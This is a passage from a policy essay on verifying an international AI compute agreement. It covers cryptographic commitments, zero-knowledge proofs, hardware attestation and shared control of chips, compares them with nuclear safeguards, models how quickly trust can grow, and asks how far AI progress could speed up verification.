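The agency assumed that the state had already built its secret factories, tested the process and made the bomb's other parts. The AI equivalent would be to assume that a rival has its data and code ready and only has to run the code. But the agency's goal for detecting missing metal was less cautious. A state could have finished its metal parts about three weeks before the agency expected to notice anything missing, although transport and assembly would have taken some of that time. The agency presumably accepted this gap because inspectors could visit only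 so often.

The IAEA's glossary also allowed longer detection times in states with the broader conclusion, the agency's finding that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Diverted material would take longer to turn into a bomb in a country with no secret factory, so inspectors can take longer to detect a diversion if they have good reason to think that the country's declaration is complete. If they are less confident, they can compensate by detecting diversion faster. By its 2022 edition, the glossary described targets that the agency sets separately for each state.

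### Fixing a record today and proving a fact later

When inspectors notice something odd, they will ask for records, and a guilty owner will want to alter them first. A cryptographic commitment makes such changes detectable. The owner keeps the record secret but hands over its digital fingerprint before anyone asks for the record, as in the sealed AI inspection described earlier. The fingerprint is computed with a hash function, and nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same fingerprint.

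A developer with 50,000 chips in 6,250 servers could keep a log, adding one line per server each day. Each line would give the job number, the chip time used and a random number. The random number prevents a rival from guessing likely entries and testing them. After 100 days the log would have 625,000 lines.

1. The developer calculates a fingerprint for each line, combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until only one is left. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree. The developer gives the last fingerprint, typically 64 characters long, to the other government.
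2. Six months later, the other government asks what server 412 was doing on day 37. The developer reveals that line and the 20 other fingerprints that connect it to the last one. The other government repeats the calculation. If the developer has changed even one digit of the line, the result will not match. The other 624,999 lines stay secret.
3. The other government then asks whether any job used more than 2.9 million chip-days, the size of the forbidden run. The whole log would answer the question but would also expose every customer's work. The developer instead supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only the answer.

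A simple game shows how such a proof is possible. A colour-blind inspector holds a red ball and a green ball that feel the same, and the host claims that they differ in colour. The inspector puts the balls behind her back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, and shows them again. The host then says whether she swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, the host could only guess, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right every time. After 20 correct answers, the inspector is convinced that the balls differ without learning which is red.

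To prove a claim about the log, software turns the sums into equations, and random checks on those equations would almost certainly expose a false total. The method is practical for simple arithmetic but not yet for training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that proving one step of fine-tuning, a lighter form of training that adjusts a finished model, takes two to four minutes on a single chip for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, so a developer would need about 1,000 chips producing proofs to keep up with each chip in training. Repeating pieces of the work on trusted computers takes far less computing.

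A proof about the log can be valid even if the log is false. A developer could enter one forbidden run as two jobs of 1.5 million chip-days each, then correctly prove that no job in the log was over the limit. But the commitment forces the developer to choose its lie before it knows what anyone will ask, and to stick to that lie when inspectors compare the log with power records or repeat parts of the work.

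Commitments could also help when a state refuses to list its military sites at the start of talks, as it may if an enemy could use the list to choose targets. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that the state commit to a complete list at the outset and reveal it piece by piece as inspections and diplomacy advance. If inspectors later found a site missing from the list, the state could not claim that it had been about to declare that site. The paper applies the idea to North Korea.

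UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a method that doesn't need a treaty partner. A state promises to limit its deployed missiles and makes a cryptographically protected declaration about its silos. Periodically, a public random number generator picks silos, and the state opens them to show satellites that they are empty. If the state had declared 200 silos empty but secretly filled 20, a draw of ten would have a 66% chance of including at least one of the 20. The state would have to open the chosen silos before it had time to move a missile out.

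*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs to track each warhead without intrusive inspections. The passport should work well for detecting contradictions in the records, but it is less convincing as a replacement for inspectors because it cannot establish that the object in a container is the warhead described.

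### Signed records and shared control

Log entries are harder to fake if the chips write them. Many chips can already do this through hardware attestation, in which a protected area of the chip records and signs which program ran. Anyone can check the signatures with a key that the manufacturer publishes, so to invent an entry, a developer must extract the chip's secret key or defeat its security.

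*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes using such hardware to prove how much compute and data a training run used and how large the resulting model was. If few secure chips were available, governments could reserve them for testing finished models. They could also check that every model on the market matched a verified run. An unmatched model would be a strong sign of cheating, but this check would miss a model that a government trained in secret and kept for its army or intelligence services.

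Shared control goes further, because it could stop a forbidden run from starting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals under which a large run would begin only after every required party had signed the request with its own key. For chips under such control, no government would need 60 days to respond. But nobody has built a prototype, and designers have yet to settle who would hold the keys and what would happen if a signatory did not answer. The control would fail in a crisis if silence counted as consent, but counting it as refusal would let any signatory halt its rivals' work by ignoring their requests.

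The number of signatures matters too. The table compares two rules for three signatories, each with a 1% chance of being unreachable and a separate 5% chance of having been bribed or hacked.

| | All three must sign | Any two are enough |
|---|---|---|
| **An allowed run is held up** | 3% | 0.03% |
| **A forbidden run gets approval** | 0.01% | 0.7% |

The political difference is probably larger. If all three must sign, China and the United States can each veto the other's largest projects. If two are enough, a third country can side with one against the other. Baker and colleagues urge caution about monitoring devices that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

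Interest in such tools extends beyond the West. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong calls for tamper-evident records held by more than just the developer. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists cryptographic audit trails and signed hardware records as options, and warns that developers' own reports do not replace outside checks.

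### A proof certified in a day

Mathematics offers a recent example of strangers accepting a claim without relying on the person who made it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude, and it was 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

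Mathematicians normally need much longer. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* notes that understanding a new result well enough to be confident in it can take months or years. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain this proof from end to end. False proofs of the hypothesis appear every year, so Alpöge's standing may have helped persuade people to spend a day on his files, but it played no part in the checking.

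The checkers had to establish that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled, that it proved that statement and not a similar one, and that every step was valid. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent program checked the full proof in about 3 minutes and another in about 28. He also published the files' fingerprints so anyone repeating the test could confirm they had the same proof.

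People still had to trust the checking programs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs and that 2026 brought a short spike of bugs in Lean's checkers. He responded by developing a new checker, along with a proof that it could not accept a false proof. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, faults in the software used to build that checker could still have undermined it, so Breitner had AI translate the checker into a second programming language. A bug would then have to affect both versions to go unnoticed. Cankaya's sealed room applies the same principle by using three groups of computers from different suppliers.

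A valid proof can also prove the wrong thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. It also reports that OpenAI released Lean code with 290 mathematics papers in October, and that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. The developer that split its forbidden run into two jobs exploited a similar gap, between a rule about jobs and a rule about training. This is why Shih and colleagues address how to turn broad aims for AI into concrete, checkable claims.

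Getting an answer in a single day also depended on earlier work. The formal statement was already in Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it, and Breitner had begun the experiments that led to his checker in July. The two sides of a treaty could get answers equally fast only if they had already agreed on its definitions and tested the equipment.

### Where proof stops

The Riemann proof was easier to check than any treaty can be in one respect, because the file contained everything that mattered. The check would have failed if Alpöge had left out a necessary step, but if a developer leaves 29,000 chips out of its log before finalizing it, every fingerprint will still match and every sum will still be correct. The developer's total depends on 625,000 claims about physical events, whereas Alpöge's main theorem depends on three standard axioms. Mathematics can establish that the total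 follows from the log's entries, but not that the entries describe every chip or that any of them is true.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about digital verification than many, and point out that cryptography already supports checking across the global internet. The comparison is fair for declared computing, but a secure connection to an online shop only proves the shop's identity and doesn't guarantee that it will send the goods.

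Each tool therefore leaves something for governments to trust or to check by other means.

| Tool | What it can establish | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Commitment** | The log has not changed since a certain date | The entries were true and complete |
| **Zero-knowledge proof** | A stated fact follows from the log | The same, and the statement covers what matters |
| **Attestation** | A particular chip ran a particular program | The chipmaker was honest and nobody extracted the key |
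| **Shared control** | Listed chips cannot start a large run without approval | Every chip is on the list and nobody can bypass the lock |
| **Fast monitoring** | A violation comes to light in time | The other side will respond |

Physical security affects nearly every row, because someone who can open a server unobserved may be able to replace its chips, feed false readings to its sensors or copy its keys. The equipment needs guards, seals and cameras, and people have to monitor these safeguards.

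The problem in the last row is political. The United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014 but did not give notice of withdrawal until 2019. In the formula, such a delay has the same effect as slow detection, because the cheater keeps collecting *T*. The victim may also prefer to forgive, since after a violation both states would still do better by returning to restraint (worth 3 to each) than by arming (worth 1). If B expects A to reason this way, the threat of an arms race will not deter B.

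### Deposits, reversible steps and equal access

A deposit could make the penalty less dependent on the victim's resolve. Each state would leave something valuable with a third party and lose it after a proven violation. If the deposit is worth *D*, and its owner keeps the income from it while complying, the condition becomes:

δᴸ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P* + (1 − δ)*D*)

With the original payoffs and a δ of 0.9, a deposit of 20 raises the longest tolerable lag from 6.6 periods to 10.4. That is a large deposit, worth almost seven periods of mutual restraint. It would not deter a state that expected a decisive victory, because that state could afford to lose the money or might then be strong enough to take it back. False alarms would also make the deposit expensive for honest states. If the third party wrongly took it in 2% of periods and the owner had to replace it each time, compliance would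 cost an average of 0.4 per period.

Software cannot easily replace the third party. *Smart treaties* (2025) examines agreements written as programs that would transfer cryptocurrency automatically when a state broke the terms. It concludes that automatic enforcement is hardly possible and that someone trusted would still have to arbitrate. A program can transfer money, but it depends on outside information about what happened in a data centre. The study also finds that ordinary money in escrow has fewer drawbacks than cryptocurrency. For the United States and China, the harder task would be finding a third party whose rulings each would accept even when it lost.

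Reversible steps limit what a state loses by trusting the wrong partner. A government could switch off a tenth of its largest clusters for three months, and switch them on again if its rival did not do the same. But reversibility also helps cheats, because it shortens the breakout time. A government can restart idle chips within hours, whereas chips stored abroad might take weeks to bring back and reinstall. Early steps could be easy to undo while the stakes are small, but later ones would have to be slower to reverse if monitoring and response still took weeks.

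Revealing a secret cannot be reversed at all, which is a good reason to release sensitive declarations in stages, as Philippe and colleagues propose.

Under reciprocal access, a government that expelled inspectors would lose its own access to its rival's data centres, and its rival would know about the expulsion the same day. The IAEA's glossaries treat obstructing inspectors as a possible way of hiding a diversion of nuclear material. Baker and colleagues note that an AI agreement could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, so inspectors would not need to prove what the state was hiding.

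Equal access is hard to define when one country has many more sites than the other. If one had 500 large data centres and the other 100, 50 visits to each country would cover a tenth of the first country's sites and half of the second's. Covering half of the sites in both would take 250 visits to the first and 50 to the second, and the first country would have more secrets at risk.

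## Whether elapsed time can be replaced

Governments that begin with small, reversible steps still have to decide how quickly to raise the stakes. The economist Joel Watson's models of this problem provide the best argument that some waiting is unavoidable. A partner that means to cheat will hold back if a much bigger opportunity is coming soon, so the stakes have to rise slowly enough that it would rather cheat early. How slowly depends largely on the partner's patience.

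### Why the stakes have to rise slowly

*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other's motives. They jointly set the stakes of their relationship, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray the other. Starting small limits what an honest partner can lose, and it gives a dishonest partner a chance to reveal itself while little is at stake.

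Suppose that B wants to cheat A. It can gain *x* by cheating on today's small agreement, or *X* by waiting *t* years for a larger one. B discounts the future at a yearly rate *r*, so a payoff *t* years away is worth only e^(−*rt*) of its full value. B cheats now only if *x* is greater than *X*e^(−*rt*), which means:

*t* > ln(*X*/*x*) / *r*

If *r* is 0.5, B values a payoff a year away at 61% of its full value. If the larger agreement offers ten times as much, A must wait more than about 4.6 years (*t*) before moving to it. If A moves sooner, B will behave well until then and cheat when it can do the most damage.

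Compliance usually brings B some benefits in the meantime, such as trade or lower military spending, which make it more willing to wait. Let *w* be a year's benefits as a share of what B could gain by cheating. If the stakes rise steadily, B cheats now only if its impatience, *r*, exceeds *w* plus the rate at which the stakes are growing. For B to cheat now rather than wait, the stakes can therefore grow by no more than *r* − *w* a year, so a tenfold rise takes at least ln 10/(*r* − *w*) years. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) derives an equivalent limit from a model with many kinds of dishonest partner. The table gives the minimum number of years for a tenfold rise.

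| B's yearly discount rate | No benefits while waiting | Benefits of 10% a year | Benefits of 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.5 | 23 | B has no reason to cheat |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

A fast AI race could put B in the bottom row. If B expects its chance to cheat to last only eight months on average, its discount rate rises from 0.5 to 2, and the wait falls to just over a year. But the same impatience makes B harder to deter, so A would need faster detection.

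AI progress could also have the opposite effect. Suppose better algorithms doubled each year what B could gain by cheating. The stakes would grow at a continuous rate of about 0.69 a year even if nobody changed the agreement. If B's discount rate were 0.5, the stakes would grow faster than B discounts the future, so B would keep waiting to cheat. A could get B to reveal itself sooner only by relying on the agreement less each year.

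In one of Hua and Watson's examples, an early test of B's honesty works only if A is committed to raising the stakes slowly even after B passes. Every dishonest partner cheats in the first period, so a partner that cooperates has proved its honesty by the second. The stakes still take until the 30th period to reach their maximum. A learns nothing more about B in that time and would prefer to go straight to full stakes. But if a dishonest partner expected A to do that, it would cooperate in the first period and cheat in the second, at full stakes.

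Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* finds that in the most efficient arrangements, honest and dishonest partners separate quickly, and honest ones can cooperate however pessimistic they are at first, though more pessimistic partners must start smaller. In a worked example from Hua and Watson, a player that is one-third confident in its partner starts at about 30% of the full stakes, while one that is one-fifth confident starts at about 17% and takes longer to reach the maximum. Governments would find it hard to commit to such a schedule, because a new leader or alarm about the latest AI model could lead one of them to skip ahead in it.

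Experiments give the general idea some support. Hua and Watson cite one by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson in which people who could choose the stakes in a two-round Prisoner's Dilemma started small to achieve cooperation. In a summary of an early research project, Watson notes that states usually agree on arms reductions in phases, because a huge, quick agreement would be disastrous for a side that kept it if the other cheated. The INF Treaty fits this less well, since the United States and the Soviet Union gave up 2,692 missiles in a single agreement. However, each kept thousands of other nuclear weapons and could send inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles.

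### Evidence that comes only with events

Governments also learn about an agreement from events they cannot bring forward, such as a change of leader. If Trump and Xi signed an AI agreement at their meeting in December 2026, it would be 25 months old when a new American president took office in January 2029. Until then, nobody could be sure it would outlast the president who signed it. In 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear deal under a new president, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. The United States might have to wait much longer to see how Xi's successor treats the agreement, because China abolished its limit on presidential terms in 2018.

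Crises are harder to predict, and they show whether an agreement holds when a government is most tempted to break it. If a serious enough crisis occurs once a decade on average, the chance of at least one is 18% in an agreement's first two years and 63% in its first ten. New START's inspections ran for almost nine years before the COVID-19 pandemic stopped them, and the war in Ukraine helped keep them from restarting. Rehearsing a crisis is a good way for governments to find out whether the hotline works and the duty officers know what to do, but it reveals much less about what a leader would do with something real to lose.

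Equipment can also have faults that appear only in use. To be 95% confident that a monitoring device fails less than once in 1,000 years of operation, engineers need about 3,000 device-years without a failure. They could run 300 devices for ten years or 3,000 devices for one, so buying more devices can shorten the trial. This helps less with faults that come with age. A seal that cracks in its third summer will pass a one-year trial, however many seals the engineers test. They could heat the seals in an oven to imitate ageing, but they would have to estimate how closely this matched three years in a data centre.

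Procedures have similar faults. Soviet officials, for example, raised their objections to the CargoScan X-ray system only after technicians had installed it.

AI may produce informative events faster than nuclear weapons did. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, Tim Fist agreed with the host that Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, was why the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI at their May summit. If new models keep changing what each government could gain by breaking an agreement, a few years might contain as many temptations to cheat as decades of the Cold War. A clean record over those years would be stronger evidence, but the agreement would also have more chances to collapse.

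### How much of the delay was avoidable

The case for a faster process depends largely on how much of the past delay was caused by deadlock, as with the test ban. Once governments wanted results, they completed the Joint Verification Experiment and sent the first INF inspectors within months, without waiting for a long record of good conduct.

These examples make the work look quicker than it was, because the INF inspectors and others who did it already had years of experience. That still supports acting early, since governments can train people and build equipment before they have agreed on anything.

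Janet Egan argues in the Center for Humane Technology interview that engineers can start building verification tools before governments settle exactly what they want to control, and that the tools should be ready when agreement comes. Daley also thinks joint testing can come before political agreement, and cites the Group of Scientific Experts as evidence, although that group was slow and worked within an established system of arms control.

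For AI, Daley proposes short testing cycles, which could begin as parallel national or unofficial exercises. Each cycle would measure what a system can detect, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. The testers would agree in advance on the kinds of cheating to guard against and disclose who funds them. A panel that both sides trust could handle the most sensitive tests, keeping the methods secret but publishing the conclusions.

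Engineers who build verification equipment before an agreement exists may build the wrong thing. Daley points out that a finished model can gain new abilities by reasoning for longer, without a new training run. Equipment designed only to detect large training runs would miss this. Fist thinks much of the same technology could help keep dangerous models away from criminals and verify a slowdown in AI development. If he is right, early work is less likely to be wasted.

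Egan also hopes that verification will let governments rely on each other's compliance without trust. Watson's calculation shows how this could save time, because monitoring reduces what B can gain by waiting. When the larger agreement offers B ten times as much and *r* is 0.5, the wait is 4.6 years without monitoring. If monitoring at the higher stakes would stop 70% of attempts to cheat before B gained anything, B's expected gain would be three times what it could get now, and the wait would fall to 2.2 years. If monitoring would stop 90%, B would expect no more from the larger agreement than from the small one, and A could move to it without waiting.

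This works only if the monitoring is better at the higher stakes. If it stopped 70% of attempts at both levels, B would still expect to gain ten times as much by waiting, so the wait would still be 4.6 years. B must also believe that the monitoring works. A government that wanted to skip the years of gradual steps would therefore need strong monitoring in place before it raised the stakes, and the delay would depend on how quickly it could build and test that monitoring.

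### When only part of the work gets faster

AI could speed up some of this work much more than the rest. Suppose building a verification system takes ten years and its steps have to follow one another. AI makes six years of the work, such as design and programming, ten times faster, but doesn't shorten the other four years of negotiation, physical testing and installation. The six years shrink to 0.6, so the whole process takes 4.6 years. Watson's calculation gives the same figure by coincidence. Even if AI did its part instantly, the process would still take four years.

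The next table gives the total time, in years, for other versions of the same ten-year process.

| Work that AI speeds up | Three times faster | Ten times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 8 | 7.3 | 7 |
| 6 years | 6 | 4.6 | 4 |
| 9 years | 4 | 1.9 | 1 |

In the middle row, once AI has made six years of work ten times faster, doubling that speed would save less than four more months, while shortening the slow steps by a tenth would save almost five.

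Software engineering is probably the best example of work that AI has made faster. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says that AI agents transformed coding over the previous year. Google has an interest in making that claim because it sells such agents, but *Conjecture Machines* also warns that scientists now face a bottleneck in validating the ideas that AI generates. In a small example from verification itself, Breitner used AI to translate a proof checker into a second programming language.

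AI speeds up a field most when computers can also check the results. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that automatic checking in languages such as Lean has removed a critical bottleneck in theoretical computer science, and predicts that fields will speed up at different rates depending on how well they can automate checking. Where checking requires a physical experiment, unchecked work tends to accumulate.

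In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists. On average, the scientists said AI saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% said they had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses.

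Checking also takes up some of the time saved. Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Someone in that group who saves seven hours therefore gains about five at most. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise.

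Scientists estimated their own savings, and Hall notes that recruiting them through online panels may have favoured frequent AI users. Google researchers led the survey and OpenAI funded the study of ChatGPT messages, and both companies sell AI to scientists. But they have little reason to exaggerate the bottlenecks, so that part of the evidence is more convincing.

Verification equipment will probably follow the same pattern. AI could write the software for a monitoring device and suggest hundreds of ways to attack it, but somebody would still have to build the device, drill into its case and see whether the alarm went off. Automated laboratories might do some of this, but Hall quotes James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford University, as saying that they can mostly handle only some chemistry experiments. If AI produces designs faster than laboratories can test them, governments will gain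 more from extra test sites than from extra designs.

### Human institutions and fast AI progress

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse make the best-known argument that institutions will fall behind. They estimate that the total mental work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by people. They expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade once it can do researchers' jobs.

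"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes how the events of 1925 to 2025 would have unfolded at ten times the speed. The atomic bomb would have been dropped on Hiroshima within three months of the Manhattan Project's start. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

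MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that AI would speed up some things more than others. If everything sped up equally, history would follow the same course, only faster. But people would still need time to think and learn, and elections would still happen every few years. The two compare this to a century of normal progress in which everybody was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They also argue that treaties can take years to negotiate, and that even AI far more capable than people might not speed this up dramatically.

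Their argument makes the earlier calculation, in which AI cut the ten-year process to 4.6 years, more worrying. If technology was also advancing ten times faster, those 4.6 years would bring as much change as 46 years at the old rate, more than four times what negotiators faced during the original process. A rule about training runs could be out of date long before inspectors were ready to enforce it.

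MacAskill and Moorhouse probably make negotiation sound slower than it has to be. Negotiators needed only days or weeks to draft the test-ban treaties of 1963 and 1974. Both treaties drew on earlier talks, and the 1963 treaty had no verification provisions, but neither suggests that negotiators need years to write an agreement their leaders want. Leaders spent most of the time deciding whether they wanted one. AI might not shorten that decision, although a frightening event could.

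Some institutional delays also come from rules that governments can change. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which met to discuss emergency approval of a COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. They suggest that one reason was a requirement to give the public at least 15 days' notice. That rule could account for only about half of the delay, but a government could shorten the notice period in an emergency.

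They also expect AI to help with cooperation. AI negotiators could search for a deal using both sides' secrets, report only the terms and delete everything else, which could save rounds of bargaining in which each side hides what it would accept. But officials have to be able to use such systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that American and British civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. They want governments to train staff and approve secure systems in advance, so that officials can use them without delay when a decision is urgent.

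Their other proposal is to slow AI development at its fastest point, which would give institutions more time without making them faster. They suggest that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down, and that rules requiring safety tests before release could have the same effect. They acknowledge that such rules would probably need international agreement, because they would otherwise favour countries that ignored them. Rivals would therefore need some verification capacity before such rules could give them time to build more.

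Waiting could also remove the reason to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that while neither the United States nor China knows which will win the AI race, each could gain from a binding promise that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country would accept such a promise if it preferred a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once a country had won, it would no longer have a reason to make that promise.
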